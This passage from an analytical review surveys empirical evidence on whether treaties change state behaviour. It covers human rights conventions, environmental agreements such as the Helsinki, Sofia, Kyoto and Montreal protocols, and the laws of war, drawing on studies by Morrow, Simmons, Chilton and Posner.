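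Year fixed effects should deal with much of the same problem if monitors became stricter everywhere at once. This may be one reason the harm Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found shrank when they added year effects. Year effects would not help if monitors became stricter mainly toward countries that had just ratified. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui checked for this in State Department reports on 15 countries, from three years before each country ratified the torture convention to three years after. They found no systematic increase in what the reports said about torture, though 15 countries is a small sample.

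David Cingranelli, who helped create one of the report-based datasets, and Mikhail Filippov object to how Fariss specified the model behind the adjusted scores and say that it extrapolates from limited data. The event records are a particular concern because they cover only the most extreme abuse. If a government stops massacring people but goes on torturing them in secret, the model may wrongly adjust its unchanged torture rating for stricter monitoring and show an improvement that never happened.

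The scores may also be correlated with ratification for reasons unrelated to the treaties. Chilton and Posner's *Treaties and Human Rights* (2018) notes that countries score better after ratifying each of the six treaties, even though some have little to do with repression. For example, the scores don't measure discrimination against women, yet they are higher in countries that have ratified the convention against it.

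### The trend that began before the treaties

Corrected scores, however, can make treaties look more effective than they are. If respect for human rights has been rising, it will correlate with the growing number of ratifications even if the treaties do nothing. Chilton and Posner observe that Fariss's scores began to improve in the 1970s, before the torture convention existed. Their graphs of the ten years before and after ratification show that the improvement began before ratification and did not noticeably speed up afterward.

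The paper then tested the treaties on torture, civil and political rights, and discrimination against women, using five ways of allowing for trends. The table shows whether ratifying the torture convention was associated with a statistically significant improvement.

| How the equation allows for trends | Ratings from monitors' reports | Fariss's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Controls for the previous year's score | No | Yes |
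| Country and year fixed effects | No | No |
| Fixed effects plus a separate trend for each country | No | Yes |
| Looks only at year-to-year changes | No | No |
| Lets effects build up over several years | No | No |

The adjusted scores make the convention look better under some assumptions about trends but not others. Across all three treaties, only five of 35 estimates showed a significant improvement. Chance alone would produce about two such results at the lenient threshold Chilton and Posner used.

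Even those five results may not reflect real effects. Chilton and Posner shuffled the ratification dates among countries 1,000 times and estimated the effect of each set of false dates. For four of the five results, the false dates often produced an effect as large as the real dates. The exception was the women's convention's effect on women's political rights, and that result would also have failed a stricter test.

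These tests make it hard to claim that the three treaties clearly improved human rights on average, but they could easily miss a real effect. An equation that uses only year-to-year changes will miss benefits that take a decade to appear. A separate trend for each country can absorb gradual improvement that the treaty caused. Some of the improvement before ratification may also come from reforms governments made to prepare for joining. Chilton and Posner did not test whether treaties work only in certain kinds of countries, which is what many of the more optimistic studies claim.

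### Courts, activists and voters

The best-known of these optimistic studies is *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, a 2009 book by Beth Simmons, who also wrote the original study of Article VIII. She argues that treaties work mainly through domestic politics. When a treaty opens for signature, a government has to take a position on an issue it might prefer to ignore. If it ratifies, lawyers can cite the treaty in court, and activists and opposition parties can accuse the government of breaking its word.

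Simmons studied 13 human rights agreements and found that seven were associated with better practices. The gains came mostly in countries that had been neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies since the Second World War. This fits the theory. People in a stable democracy already have most of the rights in question, and people in a stable autocracy cannot safely sue or organize. People in the countries in between have both a reason to use the treaty and some chance of succeeding.

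Other studies found that effects depend on domestic institutions. Lupu found that the covenant on civil and political rights improved some practices where courts were independent, and worked better where more groups in the legislature could block the government. Wade Cole found larger gains in countries with capable bureaucracies. Jana von Stein found less prohibited child labor in democracies that had ratified the convention on the minimum working age. Research on the torture convention found benefits only under leaders secure in office, perhaps because they had more to lose from lawsuits and less need to repress opponents.

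These findings are plausible, but researchers have looked for effects in many kinds of country, so some could be due to chance. If a treaty does nothing, a study that runs independent tests in 20 kinds of country still has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one effect that is significant at the 5 percent level. The results also differ on where treaties work. Hathaway found evidence of benefits in full democracies, while Simmons found them mainly in countries moving toward democracy. It would be more convincing to name the kind of country in advance and then look for the effect in new data.

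Some of the best evidence for domestic enforcement is Hathaway's finding that democracies with bad human rights records are reluctant to ratify treaties. They would have little reason to avoid treaties that had no force at home. The finding is difficult to explain as a chance pattern in data on abuse, because it is based on governments' decisions about ratification.

*Human Rights Experimentalism* (De Búrca 2017) describes another way that treaties may help citizens. Governments report regularly to a United Nations committee, domestic groups submit their own accounts, and the committee makes recommendations that activists can use until the next review. In Ireland, a coalition of more than 100 children's organizations grew out of this process and now pushes for changes in the law. De Búrca's evidence, which includes interviews with participants in these reviews, can show how a treaty gets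 used but not how much would have changed without it, since many of the same groups would probably have campaigned anyway.

### Pressure from abroad

Foreign governments could enforce human rights treaties by cutting aid or imposing sanctions, but they do so inconsistently. Richard Nielsen found that donors punished some abusers and spared their own allies. James Lebovic and Erik Voeten found that countries condemned by the United Nations human rights commission received less aid from bodies such as the World Bank, but the total they received from individual governments was no lower. A cut in aid also doesn't show that abuse fell.

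Public criticism has mixed results. Hafner-Burton found that repression increased after campaigners publicized abuses, and suggested that governments were cracking down on opponents whom the attention had encouraged. Another study found that there was probably no relationship between criticism and repression. Campaigners tend to focus on countries where abuse is getting worse, which could make criticism look harmful even if it helps. Judith Kelley and Simmons found a clearer response to lists of countries that were failing to stop human trafficking. Countries on the lists were more likely to make trafficking a crime. But a new law is easier to achieve and to observe than a fall in trafficking.

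Outside pressure seems especially weak against the worst abusers. In *Justice Lost* (2007), Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found that repressive states often joined human rights treaties but that joining mostly didn't change how they behaved. Courts and activists are least able to demand reform in these states, where it would do the most good.

### Does the public care about treaties?

If treaties work through voters, people should object more to a practice when they learn that it breaks a treaty. Researchers can test this by telling a random subset of survey respondents that the practice breaks a treaty. Random assignment removes the selection problem that affects studies of countries.

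Geoffrey Wallace asked American adults whether they supported torturing captured fighters who might know about future attacks. Those told that torture would violate international law and treaties were 6 percent less supportive. Adam Chilton asked Americans about solitary confinement in their own prisons. One group read that critics said it violated prisoners' human rights, another that it violated treaties the United States had signed, and a third read neither. Mentioning treaties raised support for reform by about 4 percent, while the general appeal to human rights had no effect. This suggests that people were responding to the legal commitment and not just to moral language.

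Tonya Putnam and Jacob Shapiro found that information about international law made Americans more willing to support government sanctions against Myanmar over forced labor, but not more willing to boycott the country's goods themselves. In Pakistan, Chilton and two colleagues asked about 600 people about four reforms to improve women's rights. Support was higher among those who knew that the United Nations had proposed them. That experiment tested an endorsement rather than a treaty obligation, but it adds evidence from outside the United States. Researchers have run most of these surveys in the United States and very few in countries moving toward democracy, where Simmons found the largest gains.

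A shift of 4 or 6 percent could matter when opinion is closely divided, but the surveys measure it moments after people read a short statement that nobody disputes. In real life, the government can reply that the treaty doesn't apply, that the prisoners are dangerous or that the critics are foreign agents. Many voters will never hear about the treaty, and those who do may still base their vote on taxes and jobs.

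## Do environmental treaties reduce pollution?

Governments benefit directly when a neighbor stops sending pollution across the border, but little when it stops torturing its own citizens. States therefore have a reason to bargain over pollution, but each also has a reason to leave the cuts to others, since it gets cleaner air from its neighbors' cuts whether or not it makes any itself. Economists call this free riding, and most of their models predict that environmental treaties will do little more than record what governments would have done anyway.

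The pooled results for environmental treaties fit that prediction, but they cover only five treaties. The best-studied treaties have quite different records.

### Acid rain in Europe

In the 1960s scientists began to link the acidification of Scandinavian lakes to sulfur dioxide from continental Europe. European and North American governments responded in 1979 with the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, which set out general principles, and later protocols added targets. States that ratified the Helsinki Protocol of 1985 promised to cut sulfur dioxide by at least 30 percent from its 1980 level by 1993. Parties to the Sofia Protocol of 1988 promised to hold nitrogen oxides, which come largely from traffic, to their 1987 level by the end of 1994. Neither protocol set a penalty for missing its target.

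Several European states stayed out of each protocol, which gave researchers a comparison group. Murdoch, Sandler and Sargent (1997), in *A Tale of Two Collectives*, modeled emission cuts in 25 European countries, and their model fitted sulfur better than nitrogen oxides. It described how governments respond to each other's pollution but did not estimate what emissions would have been without the protocols. Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, tried to estimate this for the Helsinki Protocol with data on 19 countries from 1980 to 1994. They found that countries that ratified had cut their emissions significantly, but that the protocol itself had no discernible effect.

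The Sofia Protocol did better. *Do voluntary international environmental agreements work?* (Bratberg, Tjøtta and Øines, 2003) compared 18 countries that had ratified by 1994 with seven that had not. Members' emissions fell 3.4 percent a year faster in a simple comparison, and 2.4 percent faster after controlling for income, population and the end of communism. The published version put the effect at about 2.1 percent. The comparison group was small and much poorer than the members. The data began only in 1986, so the regressions covered very little of the period before the protocol.

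### What happens when a study allows for earlier trends

Suppose a country's emissions fall by 2 percent a year before it joins a treaty and by 5 percent a year afterward, while emissions elsewhere stay flat. In an ordinary comparison, the treaty's estimated effect is 5 percent a year. If the study gives each country its own trend, the estimate is only the extra 3 percent. The lower estimate is right if the earlier decline would have continued anyway, but if the government was already cutting emissions because it expected to join, the correct figure is 5 percent a year.

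This choice made a large difference for sulfur. In *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, Aakvik and Tjøtta (2007) tested the effects of Helsinki and its successor, the Oslo Protocol of 1994, using data on 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002. Oslo set a separate emissions ceiling for each country.

| Protocol | Yearly effect without country trends | Yearly effect with country trends |
|---|---|---|
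| Helsinki | −6.2% | −3.1% |
| Oslo | −9.3% | −4.0% |

Neither estimate in the last column was statistically significant by the usual standard errors. Aakvik and Tjøtta also randomly assigned 1,000 sets of false protocols to countries, much as Chilton and Posner shuffled ratification dates. Whether the real protocols stood out depended on how the false ones were drawn. The published version, *Do collective actions clear common air?* (Aakvik and Tjøtta 2011), let each country's emissions follow its own curved path and found no significant effect of either protocol.

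This result is weak evidence that Helsinki did nothing. The 2007 version estimates a reduction of 3.1 percent a year, which would have left emissions about 22 percent lower after eight years. The standard error is 2.1 points, so the 95 percent interval for the eight-year effect runs from a 44 percent reduction to an 8 percent increase.

### A large effect that began before the protocol

Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, argues that country trends had absorbed most of Helsinki's effect. The paper instead used synthetic controls and a worldwide emissions database that goes back to 1970. It left out countries that the collapse of communism had disrupted. It also tested the Geneva Protocol of 1991 on volatile organic compounds, which include fumes from paint and fuel. The table shows emissions per person.

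| Protocol and pollutant | Period | Actual change | Estimated change without the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, sulfur dioxide | 1980–1993 | −49% | −27% |
| Sofia, nitrogen oxides | 1987–1994 | About 0 | +20% |
| Geneva, volatile organic compounds | 1990–1999 | −37.5% | −20.5% |

By these figures, Helsinki's members easily beat their 30 percent target, but more than half of their cut would have happened without the protocol. The remaining 22 percentage points are still a large effect, leaving sulfur emissions about 30 percent lower than they would otherwise have been.

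Essentially all of Helsinki's measured effect appeared before the protocol existed. Isaksen measured the effect from 1980, five years before governments signed the protocol. The gap between members and their synthetic controls was already about 23 points in 1984, and it was still about 23 points in 1994. When Isaksen started the comparison in 1987, the year Helsinki entered into force, Isaksen found no significant effect.

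Isaksen explains the early cuts as anticipation. The 1979 convention had made sulfur its main concern, and governments that expected a 1980 baseline had a reason to start cutting early. Selection could also explain the timing. Governments that had already cut sulfur sharply by 1985 could promise a 30 percent reduction with little further effort, while those that had not could stay out. The United States and Britain had both joined the 1979 convention, but they did not ratify Helsinki and were among the countries that Isaksen used most often in the synthetic controls. The early cuts were much larger in the countries that went on to ratify Helsinki, which is odd if the convention caused them. The negotiations may have changed what some governments did, but the binding promise itself seems to have added little.

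The evidence for Sofia is stronger, because the gap was close to zero in 1987 and then grew to 11 points by 1991 and 18 by 1995. The main rival explanation is European Community law. A 1988 directive limited emissions from large power plants, and from 1993 new cars needed catalytic converters. Isaksen suggests that the protocol may have led to the directives. The directives can't be the whole explanation, because the largest estimated reduction was in Switzerland, which never joined the Community, while Spain and Greece, which were members, emitted more than their synthetic controls. But Switzerland might have cut its emissions even without the protocol.

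All of these figures depend on the emissions database, which contains estimates rather than direct measurements. Its compilers calculate pollution from records of activity, such as fuel use, and assumptions about how much each activity emits.

### Kyoto and pollution that moves

The Kyoto Protocol limited emissions in developed countries but not in developing ones such as China and India. If the limits make steel more expensive to produce in member countries, some production may move to countries without limits. This is called carbon leakage. Suppose members and non-members would each have emitted 100 units without a treaty:

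| | Without the treaty | With the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 90 |
| Non-members | 100 | 104 |
| World | 200 | 194 |

The leakage rate is the increase outside the treaty divided by the cut inside it, here 4/10, or 40 percent. Because of this spillover, a difference-in-differences study would estimate an effect of −14, although world emissions fell by only 6.

Economists had tried to predict Kyoto's leakage rate with simulations. Most of the results cited in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) fall between 5 and 40 percent, but one reached 130 percent. A rate above 100 percent means the treaty raises world emissions, which can happen if production moves to places with dirtier technology.

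The same two economists then looked for leakage in actual data in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011). They compared emissions in 40 countries before and after most members ratified Kyoto in 2002. They also calculated each country's carbon footprint, which counts the emissions caused by what its residents consume and invest, wherever the goods were made. Kyoto targets reduced domestic emissions by about 7 percent but did not reduce footprints. Net carbon imports, the emissions from making imported goods minus those from making exports, rose by 17 percentage points relative to domestic emissions.

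They dealt with selection by using membership of the International Criminal Court as an instrumental variable. Countries that joined the court were more likely to have Kyoto targets, and the court has no obvious influence on carbon emissions. But governments that like international cooperation may also have voters who care about the climate, and those voters could bring emissions down without Kyoto.

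China's entry into the World Trade Organization is another complication, because it came just before most countries ratified Kyoto. The share of emissions embodied in international trade rose from about 9 percent in 2002 to 15 percent in 2007. The leakage paper handles this better because it follows trade between pairs of countries in 12 industries and includes a separate effect for each country in each year, which removes a general boom in Chinese exports. It found that a Kyoto target raised a country's carbon imports from countries without targets by about 8 percent. The effect appeared in energy-intensive industries such as metals and paper but not in textiles or wood products, which is the pattern leakage would produce.

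Both papers find that leakage happened, but their estimates of its size differ. If a country emits 100 units and Kyoto cuts that by 7, an 8 percent rise in carbon imports would cancel the cut only if those imports had started at about 88 units. Few countries import nearly that much from countries without targets. The 8 percent figure therefore suggests that leakage offset only part of the cut in most countries, while the footprint figures suggest that leakage offset the whole cut. Neither paper covers a second kind of leakage, in which members burn less fuel, its world price falls, and other countries burn more as a result.

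Researchers using synthetic controls also disagree about whether Kyoto reduced domestic emissions. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) found little evidence that it had done so in the largest countries with binding targets. Nada Maamoun (2019) estimated that it had reduced members' emissions by about 7 percent. Part of the reason may be that an effect is much harder to detect in one country than on average across many. In Isaksen's study, the average reduction in sulfur across all 12 countries was statistically significant, though no single country's reduction was.

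### Trade in hazardous waste

The Basel Convention of 1989 requires a country that wants to ship hazardous waste abroad to get the receiving country's consent first. An amendment adopted in 1995 bans such exports from rich countries to poorer ones.

Derek Kellenberg and Arik Levinson (2014) compared waste shipments between pairs of countries before and after one of them ratified the Basel Convention on hazardous waste or its Ban Amendment. They found almost no evidence that either agreement reduced the trade. The result is discouraging because free riding should be less of a problem for waste than for air pollution, since a country can refuse a shipment without waiting for others to do the same.

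But the convention only requires consent for shipments, so governments could comply while shipping as much waste as before. The convention may also have moved waste to safer facilities without changing the amount. The ban would be expected to reduce shipments to poorer countries, but it did not enter into force until 2019, five years after the study appeared. The European Union had written the ban into its own law much earlier, so the study could capture some of the ban's effect, but not the effect of the binding amendment.

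### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has the best reputation of any environmental treaty. It restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, which were once common in refrigerators and spray cans and destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. At first it required members to halve their use of the main CFCs. Later amendments required a phase-out, and countries have now stopped nearly all the production that the treaty controls.

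The protocol also made it costly to stay out. Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with non-members, and they agreed to stop importing certain products that contain them, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. An outsider loses little from such a ban when a treaty has few members, but once most of the large producers and buyers have joined, it loses both its supplies and its export markets. The restrictions also limited the shift of production to non-members, because a factory that moved there could not sell back to members. Developing countries had a further reason to join, because they got more time to comply and richer members paid much of their costs.

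Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, which left no outsiders for a standard comparison. An early study by James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, published in 1997, found that the agreed limits looked more like what governments would have chosen separately than like the result of cooperation, as Bratberg and colleagues summarize it. That may well be true of the first targets, since the United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. But the study could not test whether governments would have gone on to a worldwide phase-out without the treaty.

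In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which production of ozone-depleting chemicals kept growing by 3 percent a year. By 2065, that world had lost two-thirds of its ozone. The simulation shows how much damage the phase-out prevented if production would otherwise have kept growing. But some governments would surely have acted without a treaty as the damage became obvious, so the Montreal Protocol's own effect is probably smaller than the simulation implies, though it could still be very large.

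Measurements of the air show that the chemicals are declining and the ozone layer is responding. Luke Western and colleagues reported in 2024 that the warming and ozone-depleting effects of hydrochlorofluorocarbons, the main early substitutes for CFCs, had peaked in 2021. In 2025, Peidong Wang and colleagues compared the pattern of ozone recovery over Antarctica with the patterns that climate models produce by chance, and concluded with high confidence that the fall in ozone-depleting chemicals was driving the recovery.

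Measurements have also exposed cheating. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again within a few years. Such a quick response seems very unlikely without rules that made the production illegal, but this is a judgment about one episode and not a statistical estimate.

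### The Paris Agreement

Like the Montreal Protocol, the 2015 Paris Agreement has nearly universal membership, but it demands much less. Each government chooses its own climate target. It must submit a new target every five years and report on its progress, but it has no legal duty to meet its targets. A government can therefore comply by submitting a target that requires no change in policy. The agreement does not restrict trade with non-members, and the United States has left it twice.

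Projected global warming has fallen since the Paris Agreement was adopted in 2015. The United Nations Environment Programme's Emissions Gap Report 2025 projected about 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, compared with well over 3°C in forecasts from around the time of the agreement. But solar panels and batteries became much cheaper over the same period, and there is no similar group of countries outside the agreement to compare with, so it is unclear how much would have changed without it.

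Researchers can test national policies more easily, because countries adopt them at different times. Annika Stechemesser and colleagues (2024) examined about 1,500 climate policies in 41 countries and found 63 cases in which emissions fell sharply after governments acted, often by combining taxes or other price incentives with other measures. The Paris Agreement could have a large effect if it led governments to adopt such policies, but the study did not test whether it had.

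## Do the laws of war restrain armies?

Reciprocity does little to enforce human rights treaties, but it can help enforce the laws of war. An army that kills its prisoners gives the enemy a reason to kill prisoners in return. This threat matters more because states already at war have few other ways to punish each other.

Two sets of treaties contain most of the laws of war. The Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 limit how armies fight. The Geneva Conventions protect people who are not fighting or can no longer fight, such as civilians, prisoners and the wounded. States have revised the Geneva Conventions several times, and the current four date from 1949.

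### Scoring a century of wars

Much of the statistical evidence comes from data described in *Compliance with the Laws of War* (Morrow and Jo, 2006). The data cover wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Each row records how one side treated one enemy on one of nine issues. France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War is one row, and Germany's treatment of French prisoners is another.

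Morrow and Jo used histories and news reports to rate how serious and how frequent each side's violations were. Morrow then combined the ratings into four levels of compliance. Draft chapters that Morrow presented at a New York University seminar, IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), give the results for eight issues, excluding declarations of war. Compliance was full in 41 percent of the 947 rows of data. It was high in 32 percent, where violations were either minor or, if serious, rare. It was low in 21 percent, and in the remaining 6 percent the army more or less ignored the rules.

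At first sight, ratification made almost no difference. States complied fully in 42 percent of the cases where both sides had ratified the relevant treaty and in 39 percent of the other cases.

### Stronger responses when both sides had ratified

Morrow then used a regression to predict each side's compliance from its enemy's compliance, allowing for the issue, the balance of power, the type of government and the intensity of the war. The worse one side behaved, the worse the other did, and this response was stronger when both had ratified. In an endnote to the 2009 draft, Morrow reports that it was 26 to 43 percent stronger than when neither side had ratified, and 117 to 162 percent stronger than when only the responding side had. The main text gives the overall range as 28 to 162 percent. For example, if a side's compliance worsened by 0.8 of a level when its enemy went from rare violations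 to ignoring the rules and neither had ratified, it would worsen by about 1.0 to 1.1 levels if both had.

Morrow reached the same general conclusion in a journal article, *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), and in a book, *Order within Anarchy* (2014). Stronger retaliation can make a war more brutal, and it protects people only if the threat of it prevents violations. The draft does find that full compliance was slightly more likely when both sides had ratified.

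German prison camps in the Second World War seem to fit this pattern. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the relevant treaties, but the Soviet Union had not. *Gaming the Laws of War*, the legal scholar Adam Chilton's review of Morrow's book, reports that about 4 percent of Western prisoners died in German camps, against 57 percent of Soviet prisoners. But the Nazi leadership also saw the war in the east as a racial war of annihilation, and it might well have let Soviet prisoners starve even if Moscow had ratified the treaties.

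The regression has a similar weakness. Two armies may both behave badly because the war is long and bitter, even if neither is retaliating. And since each side's conduct affects the other's, an ordinary regression will exaggerate the response. Morrow's technical chapter, *Modeling Minutia* (2009), deals with this by using instrumental variables to predict the enemy's conduct. The results were similar, but Morrow had few suitable instruments, and they may not have removed all the bias.

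The timing of violations gives some further support. Once one side had broken the rules on an issue, the other had about a five in six chance of doing so within five days. By comparison, a side had about a 15 percent chance of committing a first violation in the whole first month of a war. Such quick responses look like retaliation, although a major offensive could also lead both armies to start breaking the rules in the same week.

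Armies also seem to have retaliated on the same issue rather than on a different one. If they had often answered attacks on prisoners with attacks on civilians, for example, armies that treated prisoners unusually badly would tend to have enemies that treated civilians unusually badly. Morrow tested 28 such links between issues. Five were statistically significant at a lenient threshold, but chance alone would produce about three, and two of the five ran in the opposite direction.

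### Ratification as a signal

A state's own ratification predicted restraint only in democracies. Democracies that had not ratified had the worst estimated record, worse than that of autocracies. Aerial bombing accounts for about a third of their extra violations. No treaty on it has entered into force, and democracies carried out most of the century's major bombing campaigns.

Morrow describes ratification by a democracy as a signal that it intends to obey the rules. If the treaty only screened out states that did not intend to comply, as von Stein argued Article VIII mostly did, ratification would predict states' behavior, but the treaty would not change it. Chilton notes that, in Morrow's theory, the laws of war reveal states' preferences without changing them.

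A treaty that only reveals intentions can still change what soldiers do, because they act on what they expect from the enemy. *Modeling Minutia* shows this with a game in which two enemy soldiers meet and each decides whether to respect the rules. If both respect them, each gets 0, and if both violate them, each gets −1. If only one respects them, that soldier gets *V*, the victim's payoff, and the violator gets *T* − *t*, where *T* is the temptation to violate the rules and *t* is the violator's personal reluctance, which varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the army.

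When armies have settled expectations and some soldiers in each still respect the rules, the share *s* who violate them satisfies:

*s*² − (*T* + *V* + 2)*s* + *T* = 0

With a temptation of 0.2 and a victim's payoff of −1.2, only 20 percent of soldiers would break the rules if they were sure that the enemy would respect them. Since they cannot be sure, others break the rules to protect themselves, and the equation gives two possible shares of violators, a low one of 28 percent that looks stable and a higher one of 72 percent. In a third outcome, everybody breaks the rules, because a soldier who expects a violation does better by violating too (−1) than by being a victim (−1.2).

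The soldiers face the same temptations in all three cases and differ only in what they expect. If ratification by both sides leads soldiers to expect restraint, it could reduce the share of violators from 100 percent to 28 percent without making anyone more humane. The game shows only that this is possible. For ratification to have this effect, soldiers also have to learn the law, usually through training and discipline.

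### Policy or indiscipline?

Retaliation is difficult when an army cannot tell why the enemy broke the rules. If a few soldiers shot prisoners against orders, a harsh response may start a cycle of revenge that neither government wants, but if the shootings were policy, a weak response may invite more. Morrow calls this uncertainty noise. Poison gas involves little noise because soldiers cannot use it unless their commanders supply it, much as only a large organization can run a frontier AI data center. Noise is much greater when civilians are killed, because any armed soldier can kill one.

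Compliance follows roughly this order. The table, calculated from figures in the 2009 draft, shows how often both enemies in a pair complied fully.

| Issue | Who can commit a violation | Pairs of enemies | Both complied fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Troops whose commanders supply the weapons | 102 | 77% |
| Armistices and ceasefires | Local commanders | 34 | 38% |
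| Aerial bombing | Pilots | 80 | 25% |
| Conduct at sea | Ship captains | 50 | 24% |
| Prisoners of war | Any soldier | 85 | 7% |
| Cultural property | Any soldier | 33 | 3% |
| The wounded | Any soldier | 59 | 3% |
| Civilians | Any soldier | 90 | 2% |

The data exaggerate the contrast between the top and bottom rows. When Morrow and Jo found no reports that a side had used chemical or biological weapons, they recorded full compliance, even if that side had no such weapons. When they had no information about a side's treatment of civilians, they assumed some violations, reasoning that even well-disciplined armies commit them. A poorly documented war could therefore be recorded as full compliance with the rules on chemical and biological weapons but as some violation of the rules on civilians. These assumptions alone are unlikely to explain differences as large as those in the table.

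Morrow classes the first four issues as having little noise. On these issues, both sides complied fully in 57 percent of the cases where both had ratified the relevant treaty (59 of 104) and in 37 percent of those where neither had (44 of 119). This 20-point difference is large, but it is a raw comparison and not an estimate of the treaties' effect.

Aerial bombing accounts for the whole gap. It never had a treaty in force, so all 80 bombing cases fall in the unratified group, and both sides complied fully in only 20 of them. On the other three issues, both sides complied fully in 24 of the 39 unratified cases, or 62 percent, which is slightly better than the rate where both had ratified. This comparison still mixes different issues and wars, so it doesn't show that ratification did harm.

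The order in the table also has a simpler explanation. Fewer violations will happen when fewer people are able to commit them, whether or not anyone fears retaliation. Once someone had broken the rules, the two sides behaved less alike on the four issues with little noise, differing by an average of 0.84 of a level, against 0.64 on the other four. We might expect the opposite if reciprocity worked better on the issues with little noise. Morrow and Jo also found that states were more likely to respond in kind to violations by individual soldiers than to violations that were state policy.

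Morrow suggests that retaliation may persuade a government to discipline its soldiers but is less likely to reverse a policy it chose deliberately. This is plausible but hard to test, because successful deterrence leaves no violations to study. The evidence that control by commanders is associated with better compliance is much stronger than the evidence that reciprocity is the reason.

### Poison gas in wartime

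The worst failure of the rules on gas came early, in the First World War. The Hague declaration of 1899 had banned projectiles designed to spread poison gas. In April 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres and argued that this was legal because it had not used projectiles. Both sides later fired gas shells, which plainly broke the rule, and gas became common on the Western Front.

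Later use of gas was mostly one-sided. Japan used it extensively from 1937 against China, which had no chemical weapons to retaliate with. Iraq used mustard gas against Iran in 1983. Britain and Germany, which both had large stocks, did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War.

This fits the legal scholar Eric Posner's argument in a short review, *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, that governments obey the laws of war mainly when the enemy's retaliation would hurt them more than the violation would help them. But a government could fear gas attacks on its own troops even without a treaty. States later agreed to destroy their stockpiles too, and that agreement is a separate test of whether treaties work.

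*Order within Anarchy* discusses two other explanations for the restraint. Jeffrey Legro argues that it depends on military culture, meaning how an army is organized and trained to fight. Richard Price argues that fear of poison grew into a taboo against chemical weapons. Morrow replies that law helped shape military practices, in which case part of the effect of military culture is an effect of the treaties.

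### Counting dead civilians

*Covenants Without the Sword* (2006), published around the same time as Morrow's work, reached a much more negative conclusion. Valentino, Huth and Croco counted the civilians each side intentionally killed in wars between states from 1900 to 2003. They found no evidence that members of the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed fewer than non-members. This was true even of democratic members, and of wars in which both sides were members.

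Military strategy and war aims mattered more. States killed significantly more civilians in long wars, wars of attrition, campaigns against guerrillas and wars for expansive aims. Valentino and his co-authors argue that armies kill civilians when they expect the killing to force an early surrender or damage the enemy's war production. Leaving out the world wars did not change their results.

The two bodies of work disagree less than they seem to. Of the eight issues Morrow pools, the treatment of civilians has the worst record. By Morrow's reasoning, treaties should also be least effective there, because any soldier can break the rules and civilians can seldom retaliate. Morrow's most consistent finding is that ratification by both sides makes each side's conduct follow the other's more closely, which can happen without any fall in the average number of people killed.

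Morrow's scores also don't always reflect how many people an army kills. Two armies may both get the worst of the four scores even if one kills 10,000 civilians and the other kills 100,000. If an army stops looting, its score may improve even though it kills just as many people.

The two studies also match bombing to different treaties. Suppose a democracy that belongs to the Geneva Conventions treats civilians well on the ground but kills 50,000 by bombing their cities. Morrow would record good conduct under a ratified treaty on civilians and bad conduct on bombing, where no treaty exists. A count of intentional killings would record only a treaty member that killed 50,000 civilians. This could explain part of the disagreement about democracies, since bombing accounts for about a third of the gap that Morrow found.

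The studies measured different outcomes, but that probably doesn't explain all of their disagreement. On the four issues where any soldier can commit a violation, enemies that had both ratified scored better in Morrow's data than other pairs of enemies. Their combined scores averaged 4.40, compared with 5.09 for the other pairs, on a scale from 2 (best) to 8 (worst). If civilians shared in that improvement, deliberate killing should have fallen somewhat. But the difference in raw averages may again reflect a different mix of issues. There were also only about a hundred wars between states in the period, so Valentino and colleagues could have missed a modest benefit. A better test would analyze Morrow's scores for civilians and bombing, and the death counts, for the same wars and with the same control variables.

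Until then, the evidence that the treaties affect how enemies respond to each other is better than the evidence that they save civilian lives.

### Allies and voters

A treaty could protect civilians even if a combatant's own membership makes no difference. The political scientists Benjamin Appel and Alyssa Prorok argued in 2018 that a combatant holds back when its allies and trading partners have ratified treaties against killing civilians, because it expects them to punish it. They tested this on wars between states from 1900 to 2003, the same period Valentino and colleagues studied, and found strong evidence that the more a combatant's allies and trading partners were committed to the treaties, the fewer civilians it killed intentionally.

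If this is right, comparing members with non-members misses much of the effect. A country that has not joined the Geneva Conventions but depends on trade with countries that have may spare civilians for fear of losing that trade. In a simple comparison, its restraint would look like evidence that membership doesn't matter.

But selection could produce the same result, because governments that would spare civilians anyway may find it easier to ally with countries that care about the laws of war. It is also hard to show that a combatant expected to be punished, because no punishment takes place when the threat of it works.

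Voters may also press governments to comply. *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, a survey experiment by Chilton, gave qualified support to the idea that democracies comply when they expect the enemy to do the same. Like the surveys on torture and prisons, though, it measured opinion rather than what governments do, and a wartime government controls much of what its voters hear about the enemy's conduct.

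### More recent wars

Morrow's data end in 1991, and Chilton gives two reasons why they may be a poor guide to later wars. First, 196 countries have now joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions, so an enemy can no longer infer much about a government's intentions from its ratification, and researchers have no non-members left for comparison. Second, Morrow studied only wars between states, and civil wars are now more common.

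Reciprocity is often weaker in a civil war because rebels may have no way to respond in kind. In 2013, Syria joined the treaty banning chemical weapons. Investigators from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons concluded that its government used the nerve agent sarin in 2017 against the rebel-held town of Khan Shaykhun.

The war between Russia and Ukraine is closer to the wars in Morrow's data, and both countries are parties to the Geneva Conventions. In October 2024 the United Nations human rights office described Russia's torture of Ukrainian prisoners as widespread and systematic. It also documented torture of Russian prisoners by Ukrainian forces, mostly soon after capture and before the prisoners reached official camps. Joint ratification did not produce equal restraint. Yet the two governments have exchanged thousands of prisoners, which gives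 each a reason to keep the other's soldiers alive.

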